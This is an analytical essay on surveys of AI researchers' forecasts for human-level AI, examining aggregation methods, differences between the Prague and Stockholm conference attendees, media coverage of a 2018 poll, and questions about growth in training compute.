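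Whether the median is better than the mean is unsettled. Hora and colleagues found that the median gives better calibrated results when the experts are independent and well calibrated themselves (events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). It also gives a narrower forecast when the experts' curves have the same form and differ only in position and width. Conference attendees read the same papers and talk to one another, so they are hardly independent, and gamma curves with different shapes don't meet the same-form condition. Adamczewski used the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether the analyst combines dates or probabilities. He rated his confidence that it improved on the mean as "very low", but its effect on the numbers as high. In all the cases he plotted, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, as it does for Anna, Boris and Clara.

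The 2018 attendee survey included separate calibration questions, and 41 of the 157 people who completed the survey gave a probability of 0% or 100% on at least one of them. The researchers considered such certainty about the future a basic error unless the forecaster has inside information. The median method still counts these 41 people the same as everyone else.

When the researchers added this distinction to their statistical model, it had no clear relationship with how soon people expected any of the scenarios, but it was clearly related to how much uncertainty they expressed about the 99% scenarios. The researchers called the results inconclusive and suggested a more carefully designed experiment. Still, the results give no sign that overconfident respondents were pulling the median dates in one direction.

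### Why the means are so late

The mean dates in the preprint are far later than the medians because a few very late answers pull them up. The mean could include any answer up to 5,000 years, the cutoff for "never". Among 157 respondents, a single answer of 5,000 years raises the mean by about 32 years, which is more than the median forecast for 90% of tasks.

Setting a lower maximum for answers reduces the effect of extreme forecasts on the mean but doesn't eliminate it. Müller and Bostrom's menu stopped just under 3,000 years ahead, and their mean 90% date was still 2183, more than a century after the median. In the 2023 author survey, respondents typed their answers into text fields, and the means no longer reflected the group's opinion. For a 50% chance of HLMI, Adamczewski gives a median answer of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean about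 457,000.

This also explains why, in the 2018 attendee survey, the mean date for 90% of tasks was later for narrow systems than for a broadly capable system. Those forecasts are inconsistent, since a single system that could do 90% of tasks would also meet the milestone set for narrow systems collectively. One or two very late dates for narrow systems would be enough to produce this result.

Leaving "never" answers out of the mean makes such a reversal easier. Suppose 99 people expect narrow systems in 30 years and a broadly capable one in 40, while one more person answers 4,000 years for narrow systems and "never" for a broadly capable one. The mean is then about 70 years for narrow systems but 40 for the broadly capable system, even though everyone expects the broadly capable system later, if ever. Something like this may have happened in 2018, but typing errors could have had the same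 effect.

### The people who answered "never"

The fifteen people who answered "never" for the 99% scenarios were almost 10% of the 157 respondents, so it matters how analysts count them.

A median can include the fifteen "never" answers, since "never" is later than every date. Counting from the earliest, the median of all 157 answers is the 79th. Without the fifteen, 142 answers remain and the median falls between the 71st and 72nd, seven or eight places earlier. Dropping them can't make the median later, but it may also leave the year unchanged, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many of those near the middle may have given the same one.

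The choice matters more with mean probabilities. If the fifteen count as giving a 0% chance at every date, the mean of all 157 curves can never rise above 90.4%, even if everyone else reaches 100%, whereas the mean without them can approach 100%. The aggregate 90% date for 99% of tasks could be a few decades away or thousands of years away, depending on how the analyst treats these fifteen respondents. The median curve avoids this problem because well over half of the respondents expect the milestone eventually.

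Counting "never" as a 0% chance may be too strong. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will one day do 99% of human tasks can name a 50% date but not a 90% date. Müller and Bostrom's respondents did answer this way, with only two ticking "never" for the 10% date and seven for the 50% date, against 28 for the 90% date. A gamma curve can't represent that opinion either, because it always rises toward 100%. To include such people properly, an analyst would need a curve that levels off below 100%, for example at 60%.

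### Do the answers agree with each other?

The fixed-date questions overlap with the first scenario, so comparing the answers helps check whether respondents were consistent. If AI can do 40% of tasks after five years and 60% after ten, a straight line between the two reaches 50% at about seven and a half years. When respondents gave a 50% date for that milestone directly, the median was ten years.

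The mismatch is real but small. At least half of the respondents said AI would be able to do 60% or more of human tasks in ten years. To be consistent, they should have expected it to pass 50% sooner, so at least half of the direct answers should have been below ten years. But few people would answer a question like this with "seven and a half" or even "eight". If enough respondents rounded up to ten, that alone would explain the difference.

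The questions also differ slightly in meaning. Respondents gave a best guess at a share, without probabilities, for one question and the date at which the probability reaches 50% for the other. A respondent who guessed optimistically on the first and thought harder about delays on the second would produce the same pattern.

Much larger inconsistencies appear in the author surveys, where half of the respondents give dates for fixed probabilities and the other half give probabilities for fixed dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years based on the answers of people who gave dates, and within 34 years based on the answers of people who gave probabilities. The raw answers differ similarly, with a median of 20 years for a 50% chance among people who gave dates, and medians of 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40 years among people who gave probabilities.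 Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

The attendees' inconsistency runs in the opposite direction, with fixed dates leading to the earlier forecast. The gap is also smaller, at two and a half years compared with 17, probably in part because the same people answered both sets of questions. Someone who has just written 60% for 2028 is reminded of their own view when the next question asks about 50%. The author surveys give each person only one form, so nobody can reconcile their answers to the two.

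The researchers asked attendees for dates in all five scenarios and never had a separate group give probabilities for fixed years, so the attendees' answers may be less stable than they look. If asking for probabilities had made their forecasts later, as it did the authors' forecasts, the median for 90% of tasks might have been considerably longer than 25 years.

In the fixed-date answers, the median share rises by four percentage points a year between 2023 and 2028. At that rate it would reach 90% after 17.5 years, but when asked directly, respondents gave 25 years. The two answers are consistent if respondents expected progress to slow once AI had taken over the easier tasks, and the long wait they forecast between 90% and 99% suggests that they did.

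## Why people at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates

People surveyed in Prague gave earlier dates than those surveyed in Stockholm, a difference the pooled medians don't show. At the HLAI conference in Prague, the median answer for a 50% chance of AI doing 90% of human tasks was 15 years, according to the highlights that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published with the journal version. The median for the whole sample was 25 years. Since the whole sample includes the Prague answers, the Stockholm median must have been 25 years or more, at least a decade later than the Prague median.

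The groups may have differed in other ways, though. For example, if Prague drew more company founders or more people living in Europe, the gap might have little to do with the conference itself. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee used a regression to separate the effect of the conference from these characteristics.

### The regression

For each scenario the researchers fitted two equations. One predicts the logarithm of a respondent's 50% date, in years from 2018. The other predicts the logarithm of the number of years between the 10% and 90% dates, which they used as a measure of uncertainty:

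log(50% date) = a + role + region + b · HLAI + c · female + error

log(90% date − 10% date) = a′ + role′ + region′ + b′ · HLAI + c′ · female + error

HLAI equals 1 for attendees in Prague and 0 for attendees in Stockholm, so the coefficient b is the average difference between Prague and Stockholm attendees with the same role, region and gender. The roles were graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder. Region was the continent where a person lived, with Africa, South America, Oceania and unknown locations grouped together. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 119 were attendees in Stockholm and 45 in Prague. The researchers dropped seven whose jobs, such as sales or journalism, didn't fit any of the roles.

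Logarithms suit these answers because they compare times by ratio. Going from 10 years to 20 counts the same as going from 100 to 200, so one answer of 1,000 years can't dominate the result. Raising e to the power of a coefficient converts it to a ratio. For a single system that can do 99% of human tasks, the coefficient is −0.774, and e^(−0.774) is about 0.46, so Prague attendees' 50% dates were about 46% as far away as those of comparable Stockholm attendees.

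This assumes natural logarithms. The preprint doesn't specify the base, but the researchers used R, which defaults to natural logarithms. With base-ten logarithms, the ratio would be 17%, and the equivalent ratio for narrow systems at 90% would be 21%. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with medians of 15 years in Prague and 25 overall.

| Scenario | b (50% date) | Prague dates relative to Stockholm | p-value | b′ (10% to 90% range) | Prague range relative to Stockholm | p-value |
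|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow systems | −0.378 | 69% | 0.061 | −0.527 | 59% | 0.043 |
| 90%, narrow systems | −0.676 | 51% | 0.002 | −0.855 | 43% | 0.001 |
| 90%, broadly capable system | −0.687 | 50% | below 0.001 | −0.705 | 49% | 0.004 |
| 99%, narrow systems | −0.624 | 54% | 0.002 | −0.624 | 54% | 0.019 |
| 99%, broadly capable system | −0.774 | 46% | below 0.001 | −0.758 | 47% | 0.005 |

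A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the conference made no difference. For the four harder scenarios, chance is a poor explanation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. A coefficient of −0.676 with a p-value of 0.002 implies a best estimate of about half as long, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a third to just over three quarters as long.

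People at the same conference still disagreed widely. Together, the characteristics account for about 16% of the variation in the 50% dates for a broadly capable system at 90%, and for only 6% to 8% in the other scenarios. (The preprint gives identical figures for the two 99% scenarios, which looks like a copying error.) Many people in Stockholm must therefore have given earlier dates than many in Prague.

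The regression also leaves out everyone who answered "never", because "never" has no logarithm. The preprint doesn't report how many of these answers came from each conference. If most came from Stockholm, the coefficients understate the true difference of opinion.

### Does the effect hold for every scenario?

According to the preprint's abstract, the conference had a statistically significant effect on all the forecasts. But the p-value for the 50% date in the nearest scenario is 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This effect counts as significant only because the loosest threshold in the researchers' table key is 0.1, and the p-value rose to 0.116 when they added a variable based on the calibration questions.

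The significance threshold matters because the table has so many coefficients, including ten for the conference and 90 for role, region and gender. At a threshold of 0.1, chance alone would make about nine of those 90 look significant, and twelve do. There is stronger evidence for the conference effect, since all ten of its coefficients are negative and nine have p-values below 0.05. The exception is the forecast for half of all tasks, which is the researchers' own threshold for transformative AI.

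The journal version's narrower claim, which covers only the more extreme scenarios, fits the p-values better, but the evidence doesn't establish that forecasts for the current decade were "similar". The preprint's best estimate is that Prague attendees' forecast times to the nearest scenario were 69% as long as other attendees', with an interval from about 46% to 102%. That interval is compatible both with no difference and with the halving seen in the other scenarios.

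A halving from ten years to five would be harder to detect here because people who answer in round numbers have few choices between the two. The journal's phrase may also cover the questions about the share of tasks AI could do in 2018, 2023 and 2028, which the regression in the preprint didn't include.

### Were Prague attendees more certain?

Both versions of the paper also describe the Prague attendees as less uncertain, or "more precise" in the journal version. This is true when measured in years, since the range between their 10% and 90% dates was about half as wide. But their dates were also about half as far away, and halving the time to each date also halves the range between them.

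A Stockholm attendee might give 30, 50 and 100 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for a broadly capable system at the 99% level. Multiplying each answer by 0.46 gives about 14, 23 and 46 years and narrows the range from 70 years to 32. Someone who gave these shorter answers would expect the system sooner but would be no more certain of the date in proportion to how far away it is. In both forecasts, the 10% date is three fifths of the 50% date, and the 90% date is twice the 50% date.

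In the bottom three scenarios in the table, the ratios in the two columns are nearly equal, so scale explains nearly all of the extra precision. In the other two scenarios, the range shrinks by about 15% more than the dates do. Prague attendees may have been slightly more certain about narrow systems at 50% and 90%, but that difference is small compared with the margin of error on the coefficients.

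The researchers could have tested this directly. They estimated each pair of equations together using seemingly unrelated regressions, which they describe as a more efficient version of ordinary least squares. This method can gain precision when a person's errors in the two equations are related, as they surely are here, since someone who gives an unexpectedly late 50% date will usually give a wide range as well. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* lists equations with the same predictors as one of two well-known cases in which the joint method reduces to ordinary least squares. The two equations here have the same predictors, so separate regressions would have produced the same coefficients.

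Joint estimation would still have helped in comparing b with b′, because it shows how far the errors in the two estimates move together. The preprint reports no such comparison. In one of the five scenarios, it reports signs of heteroscedasticity, meaning that the errors were more scattered for some kinds of respondent than for others. The researchers considered this harmless because their method would then become ordinary least squares, but uneven scatter can distort p-values there too.

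### Where people lived and what they did

The other characteristics had weaker and less consistent effects. Founders gave the earliest dates for narrow systems at 50%, while students and researchers gave dates about twice as far away (p = 0.093 and 0.070). At 99%, the differences between roles were small and went in both directions. Only seven women took part, so the coefficients for gender mean very little.

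In every scenario, people living in Asia put the 50% date about 1.5 to 1.9 times as far away as people living in North America did. The 2016 author survey found the reverse. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 30 years to HLMI for Asian respondents and 74 for North Americans.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee classified people by current residence, whereas the author survey classified them by where they came from. A researcher from Shanghai who works in California would count as North American in the attendee survey and Asian in the author survey. The difference in the attendee survey may also be due to chance, because the preprint compares each region with all the others combined and never tests Asia against North America. Either way, the reversal is a reason not to treat either survey's region results as settled facts about national opinion. The conference effect has more support,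 because other surveys of AGI researchers found results in the same direction.

### The Prague poll

GoodAI and SingularityNET's poll at the HLAI conference got far more attention than the academic survey. According to Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, the poll's main result was that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years. Another 28% thought it would take twenty years, and 2% thought it would never exist.

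Other reports describe the largest group differently. In *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018), Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer and one of the main organisers, said that midway through the conference more than 40% of respondents had answered "within the next five to 10 years". Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) gives the final figure for the same period as nearly 40%.

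The poll's result depends on which wording it used. If "within ten years" was the earliest option, 37% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2028 and 65% by 2038, so the median date fell between those years. If the option was "five to ten years", the poll may also have offered an earlier one. The three published percentages add up to only 67%, and the missing third could include people who expected human-level AI within five years or after 2038, and people who had no opinion. If at least 13% of all respondents chose an earlier option, at least half expected human-level AI within a decade.

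Neither these reports nor GoodAI's own summary gives the number of respondents or the exact question. Robitzski refers to human-level AI and Future Timeline to AGI, terms that some people at the conference treated as synonyms and others did not. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls the poll a "practice survey" for a planned worldwide survey of public opinion and invites readers to suggest improvements. In answers to other questions, respondents most often named military uses as a worry (59%) and healthcare as the sector they expected AI to transform (46%).

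Respondents didn't have to be researchers. In *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa (2018), wrote that the conference had an extra "Future of AI" track for a wider audience, and he thanked "all the AI enthusiasts" who came. Investors and curious locals could presumably answer the online poll too.

The coverage left out most of this. Future Timeline's headline attributed the five-to-ten-year forecast to "experts", and the article called the respondents "industry leaders". Robitzski's article for the news site Futurism, which the World Economic Forum republished, also had "experts" in its title. He wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was coming "sooner rather than later". In the published results, the ten-year answer was the most popular, but only a minority chose it, and the respondents were people who had chosen to attend a conference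 on human-level AI.

Future Timeline quoted Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET's chief executive, as saying the results suggested that "an increasing number of experts" expected machines to surpass human intelligence sooner than people commonly thought, though one poll can't show an increase. Goertzel also had a stake in the answer, since he said his company was working toward human-level AI within a decade.

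The 45 Prague answers to the 2018 attendee survey are better evidence than the poll of what people at the conference believed, because the researchers approached attendees at random, emailed each one a link, defined the tasks and asked for probabilities. The Prague median for 90% of tasks was 15 years, similar to the poll's median, which was probably between ten and twenty years. But human-level AI presumably requires more than 90% of tasks, so a single system that can do 99% of them is a closer match. The pooled median for such a system was 50 years. Applying the 46% ratio gives about 23 years for Prague, though the true figure was probably somewhat higher because the pooled median already includes the Prague answers. The randomly approached attendees may therefore have been more cautious than the people who answered the poll, although the difference in wording could also explain the gap.

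### Guesses from the stage

On the last day, the organisers encouraged some participants to name a date for human-level AI, almost entirely for fun. Robitzski advised readers to take the answers with "an entire shaker of salt", because some were jokes and others were total guesses.

| Speaker | Position in 2018 | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel Kordik | Czech Technical University; co-founder of Recombee | Five years or later |
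| Ben Goertzel | Chief executive of SingularityNET | 8 December 2026 |
| Marek Rosa | Chief executive of GoodAI | Ten years |
| Ryota Kanai | Chief executive of Araya, a Tokyo company that studies artificial consciousness | 2030 |
| John Langford | Principal researcher at Microsoft | Maybe 20 years |
| Tomas Mikolov | Facebook AI Research | 50 years |
| Kenneth Stanley | University of Central Florida and Uber AI Labs | Between 20 and 2,000 years |

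Goertzel chose his sixtieth birthday, joking that he would delay human-level AI until then so he could have a great party. He was serious about the general timeframe, though. In a separate answer, he said he believed people were less than ten years from creating human-level AI because the core algorithms already existed and researchers only needed to connect them differently. The National Pulse's *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027* reports that he later told a conference AGI could arrive as early as 2027.

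Rosa said he had no idea in which year human-level AI would arrive, and that he chose ten years because anything can happen in that time. Elsewhere at the conference, he had declined to predict either three years or thirty, but said he was confident that it could happen "any day". Kordik thought human-level AI was too hard to define for a firm date. Stanley gave a range wide enough to fit almost any outcome after 2038.

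Kanai's 2030, twelve years away, is the median of the seven guesses, which would fit the poll. But the three earliest guesses after Kordik's came from the heads of companies trying to build such systems. Langford and Mikolov, who worked at large technology companies with mainstream research groups, gave later dates. Seven people are far too few to establish a pattern.

Other speakers were more sceptical than the headlines implied. Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, saw "absolutely no indication" that AGI was near and thought it might never come. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER said only that AGI might arrive within fifty years. Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, thought general AI was almost a brand name for a very loose idea. She preferred to talk about lifelong learning, a narrower goal she considered close.

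### Optimism or better information

By 2018, AGI researchers were already known to predict earlier dates for human-level AI than other AI researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had collected public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but about sixty years between the least optimistic. This resembles the 2018 result, since halving the time until each predicted date also moves distant dates by many more years than near ones.

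The collection is small, with 13 predictions by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers, and it depends on who chose to make a public statement. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, notes that such people give earlier dates than people whom researchers survey more randomly. She offers three explanations for the gap between the groups:

- AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are when they estimate how long a plan will take.
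- They may know more. If human-level AI really is near, the people closest to the work would see it first, and the news would take time to reach everyone else.
- People who already expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it.

The third explanation, selection, can produce a large gap even if everyone is equally well informed. For example, 1,000 AI researchers might have the same evidence but weigh it differently, so that 300 expect human-level AI in 20 years, 400 in 40 years and 300 in 80 years. If 20% of the first group, 5% of the second and 1% of the third go into AGI research, that field has 83 people. Of these, 60 expect human-level AI in 20 years, so the median is 20 years. The median for the 917 who stay in other fields is still 40 years, twice that of the AGI researchers, as in the 2018 survey.

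The example also shows why selection distorts the smaller group more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that most of the bias should be among AGI researchers, because other AI researchers are far more numerous and losing a few optimists barely changes their median. It puts the bias at no more than about two decades, roughly the whole gap between the two groups. People who expect rapid progress are also probably more likely to go into AI at all, so the Stockholm attendees may have been too optimistic as well, and their dates are not a neutral standard for judging Prague's.

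Grace hoped that the shape of the forecasts might show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers underestimate the difficulty of their own projects, their dates might all be shorter by the same fraction. If selection explains the gap, their answers might look like the early part of everyone else's. If they have better information, there might be dates that no insider predicts, or their answers might fall in a narrower band. She concluded that all of these would produce similar graphs. The near-uniform halving in the 2018 survey looks most like the first pattern, but a regression on logarithms estimates one ratio for the whole group, so it would give a uniform halving even if the true ratio varied.

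### The four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey allows a more detailed comparison because four groups with different outlooks answered the same question. According to Müller and Bostrom, most of the AGI attendees did technical work. Most attendees of the philosophy conference did not, and they were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. The members of the Greek association were all published researchers. The hundred most cited authors were older than the average academic and often based in the United States.

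| Group | Answers | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI meetings | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Hundred most cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

AGI attendees gave the earliest median 50% and 90% dates, but the gap was smaller than in 2018. Counting from when each group answered, the AGI attendees' 50% date was about three quarters as far away as that of the most cited authors. The 10% dates hardly differed, and the Greek researchers gave the earliest. The AGI attendees' 90% date was only five years earlier than that of the most cited authors. The mean 50% dates for these two groups were nearly the same, at 2073 and 2072, though a few very late answers strongly affect both.

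AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives different dates for the most cited authors (2022, 2040 and 2075), which would make their 50% date the same as the AGI attendees'. But those are the figures for all four groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong line.

The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Assuming that machines could do most human professions, the median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that they would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years, while the most cited authors gave 50%. Among the AGI attendees, 46% also chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software) as one of the approaches that might contribute most, but none of the most cited authors did.

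On average, AGI attendees gave a 24% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their early dates, though they may still have been overconfident about their own technical plans. People who believe that AI is dangerous may also be drawn to a conference on AGI for that reason.

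The survey gives little support to the idea that general expertise in AI leads to earlier dates. The most cited authors were not among those who gave the earliest dates. Attendees of the philosophy conference, most of whom did no technical work, gave nearly the same median 50% date as the two groups of established researchers. However, career citations measure past influence, and a senior researcher might know less than a younger one about the newest methods.

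Selection also affected who answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether many sceptics had done the same, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the group of most cited authors. Three then answered. The one from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from the most cited group gave dates earlier than their group's median. Three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were missing. Müller and Bostrom didn't press non-respondents in the AGI group because that group already seemed to them biased in the opposite direction.

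### What could tell the explanations apart

Selection very likely explains part of the gap in 2018. People choose their field partly based on what they think is achievable, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this had no effect. It is less clear that the Prague attendees knew something the Stockholm attendees didn't.

The case that some AGI researchers are better informed has become stronger since then. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges the selection problem but argues against dismissing people who work directly on AGI, because they can see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. The review concludes that progress will probably be slower than they predict, perhaps by only a few years.

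That argument is about people with access to unreleased models, and it doesn't fit the 2018 Prague conference well. A few speakers came from DeepMind and Facebook, but many attendees worked on cognitive architectures or on combining neural networks with logic. The large language models of the following years came mainly from the machine-learning research presented at conferences like ICML. Anyone with advance knowledge of that approach was at least as likely to be at ICML in Stockholm as in Prague.

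The early arrival of transformative AI wouldn't prove that the Prague attendees were better informed, because people who had joined the field out of optimism would also be right if progress happened to be fast. Detailed short-term forecasts would be a better test, especially if they included developments that failed to happen. An optimist would wrongly predict those, while a well-informed forecaster should be right more often about both what happens and what doesn't.

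A study that followed the same people from before they chose a specialism would separate the explanations more directly. If selection explains the earlier dates, students who later go into AGI research should already expect human-level AI earlier than their classmates do. If the work teaches them something, their forecasts should change after they join the field. Zhang and colleagues showed that researchers can recontact respondents after three years, but all 49 repeat respondents had published at major machine-learning conferences before the first survey.

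Researchers could also have the two groups exchange evidence and then forecast again. If AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they had information the others lacked, sharing it should bring the others' dates closer to theirs. If the gap remained after both groups understood each other's reasons, different starting assumptions would be the likelier cause. Researchers could check whether AGI researchers are overconfident about their own projects by asking them separately about their own approach and rival approaches.

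The Prague conference allowed an easier test, because only one of its three series, AGI, was explicitly about building general intelligence. If belief in AGI draws people to the subject, the AGI attendees should have given the earliest dates, and the neural-symbolic specialists should have given dates closer to those from Stockholm. The regression grouped all of them under the label "HLAI", so its coefficients can't show whether the dates followed this pattern.

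## Computing power, missing breakthroughs and possible paths

The last two of the eight main questions in the 2018 attendee survey were about computing power. Respondents judged how long a steep rise in the computation used to train AI systems would continue, and how much faster research would go if every researcher had unlimited computing power. The survey had no question about which breakthroughs were still missing or which approach was most likely to succeed. Respondents could write about such things in comment boxes, and 54 people left 119 comments, but Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee left discussion of these comments for later work. Most of what is known about attendees' views on breakthroughs and paths comes from a poll and a workshop in 2009, one person's account of the Prague meeting, and later interviews.

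If computing power is the main obstacle to a milestone, its date depends largely on spending, because companies can buy more computing power. The date is much harder to forecast if the milestone requires an idea that no one has had yet, since money can't buy one.

### The trend in training compute

For the trend question, respondents saw a chart that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had published earlier that year. It plotted the computation used to train a number of milestone AI systems over the previous six years. This computation, usually called training compute, had doubled every 3.5 months. Respondents gave the probability that the trend would continue for another five years and another ten.

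The researchers combined the answers into a survival function, which gives the chance that the trend will still be going after a given time. The aggregate chance that it would last ten years was above 75%, so the chance that it would last five must have been at least as high.

Five years is 60 months, or about 17 doublings, which multiply training compute by about 145,000. Over ten years, the same growth multiplies it by about 21 billion. If a training run cost one million dollars in 2018 and computation then became a thousand times cheaper over ten years, a run 21 billion times as large would still cost about 21 trillion dollars, roughly a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year.

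Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The chart used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the amount, so exponential growth appeared as a straight line that looked reasonable to extend by a few years. The trend was also only six years old. If one knows only a trend's age and assumes that the present is a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts ten more years is 6/(6 + 10), or about 38%. Respondents gave a probability at least twice as high.

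Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has since measured growth of about fivefold a year in the training compute of leading models. That is a doubling about every five months. The gap between 3.5 months and five sounds small, but it compounds:

| Years from 2018 | Growth if compute doubles every 3.5 months | Growth at fivefold a year | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11-fold | 5-fold | 2 |
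| 5 | 145,000-fold | 3,125-fold | 46 |
| 8 | 180 million-fold | 390,000-fold | 460 |
| 10 | 21 billion-fold | 9.8 million-fold | 2,100 |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI and Epoch AI did not choose exactly the same systems, but that can hardly account for a 46-fold difference after five years. Read strictly, the trend on the chart did not last. For the ten-year forecast to come true, training compute would now have to grow more than 50,000-fold in two years. The cost, which respondents could have worked out in 2018, is a stronger reason to think the 75% estimate was too high than this one miss, since events with a 75% chance fail to happen a quarter of the time.

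The forecast has held up well if read loosely, since training compute is still growing exponentially. The preprint's caption for the results refers to "continuing exponential increases" without giving a doubling time, and some respondents probably meant only that growth would stay very fast. The preprint doesn't separate them from people who took the 3.5-month doubling time literally, so the 75% figure can't be clearly judged right or wrong.

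A table of earlier forecasting studies in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) lists 18 months as the doubling time Amodei and Hernandez found for training compute. This must be a slip, perhaps a confusion with the 18 months often quoted for Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. At that rate, training compute would grow about 100-fold in ten years instead of 21 billion-fold.

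### Would unlimited computing power be enough?

In the second question, respondents used a scale to estimate how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing power. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report that 51.2% chose an increase of 100% or more, which means progress would be at least twice as fast. The figure fits 84 of the 164 people who completed the survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the answers as a general consensus that the effect would be positive. That is true but not very informative, since it is hard to see how unlimited computing power would slow research.

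If researchers spend a share s of a project waiting for computation, removing the wait makes the project 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so doubling the speed corresponds to a share of one half. On this simple model, slightly more than half of the respondents thought that a lack of computing power accounted for at least half of the time AI progress takes. Someone who thought the share was exactly half, and who expected AI to do 90% of human tasks in 25 years, would expect it in 12.5 years with unlimited computing power. Those 12.5 years would be spent on other things, such as having ideas, collecting data or waiting for people to finish their work.

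The answers don't suggest that most respondents saw computing power as the only bottleneck. But it may still have been an important one, because the 51.2% could include people who expected progress to be ten or a hundred times as fast.

The question is also difficult to interpret because, in its scenario, all researchers received the computing power, and many academics in 2018 had access to only a few processors. A professor might expect a large effect because hundreds of university groups could run the experiments that Google could already run. That answer would reflect how unevenly computing power was distributed among researchers, and it wouldn't imply that the best-equipped laboratories needed more of it.

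Another problem is that most respondents probably took "unlimited" computing power to mean something more modest, such as never having to wait for a machine. With literally unlimited computing power, researchers could use very crude methods, such as generating every possible program up to a certain length and keeping the ones that perform best. Anyone who took the word literally should therefore have expected progress to far more than double.

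Computing power also helps researchers find ideas, because a team that can run a thousand experiments instead of ten will learn sooner which of its ideas work. A respondent could therefore believe that a major breakthrough was missing and still expect unlimited computing power to double the rate of progress. The distinction between computing power and ideas has become even less clear now that AI companies are trying to build systems that do AI research. If they succeed, they could use more computing power to run more of these systems.

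People at the AGI-09 conference had seemed to think resources mattered less. The organisers asked them for dates with and without a large increase in funding, and AI Impacts reports that the predictions changed by only a few years when participants imagined an extra 100 billion dollars (or one billion in some copies, because of a typing error). That much money would have bought an enormous amount of computing power in 2009, so the participants must have thought either that they lacked ideas that money couldn't buy quickly, or that the field was too small to spend it well. Comparing the two surveys is not a fair test of whether opinion had changed, though, since one had 21 participants from a specialist meeting and the other had eight times as many, mostly from mainstream conferences.

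Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee wrote that the answers to the compute questions, together with the rising estimates of how many tasks AI could do, suggested some consensus that AI progress would continue for a decade at the pace of the previous six years. But the trend question was about training compute, which is an input to research. Respondents could expect compute to keep doubling while also expecting each doubling to achieve less than the one before.

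Gruetzemacher and colleagues went further in the highlights of the journal version, writing that the forecasts about computing power suggest that "extreme labor-displacing AI" is plausible within the decade. This follows only if training compute keeps growing, the growth speeds up research, and the faster research gets AI to about 90% of human tasks within ten years. The two questions are relevant only to the first two steps. Respondents had already addressed the third directly when they gave a median of ten years for a 10% chance of the 90% scenario, and that forecast is better evidence for the claim than their answers about computing power.

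### Missing ingredients

An AI safety researcher who spoke on a panel at the Prague meeting wrote shortly afterwards that nearly everyone there agreed that current deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lacked some key ingredients for AGI. According to this account, AGI needed new paradigms that researchers either hadn't discovered or didn't yet know how to make work well. The researcher considered this good news, since it meant that AGI was further off than the successes of deep learning made it feel, and withheld the list of missing ingredients for fear of helping someone build AGI.

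This is one person's impression from four days of talks and conversations, not a count of opinions. It is plausible because two of the three conference series in Prague existed to promote alternatives or additions to plain neural networks. But it is surprising that Prague attendees gave dates about half as far away as people in Stockholm did, when they apparently thought the field's most successful method wouldn't be enough.

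The most likely explanation is that many of them believed they were already working on what was missing. Goertzel, for example, claimed that the core algorithms existed and only needed to be connected differently. If that explanation is right, the early dates rested on confidence in approaches such as cognitive architectures and neural-symbolic systems. If AI can do 90% of human tasks by the early 2030s mainly because of larger neural networks, the Prague median will have been about right, even though many of the respondents rejected that approach.

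At least one important ingredient had already been published by 2017, when researchers at Google described a neural network design based on attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs which parts of its input matter for each step. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) credit this work with a generation of language models markedly better than the last. By early 2019 these models could do elementary reading comprehension without being adjusted for that task. Much larger models of the same broad type now write, translate and program. If the Prague attendees meant that deep learning needed a wholly different foundation to become broadly useful, later progress counts against that view.

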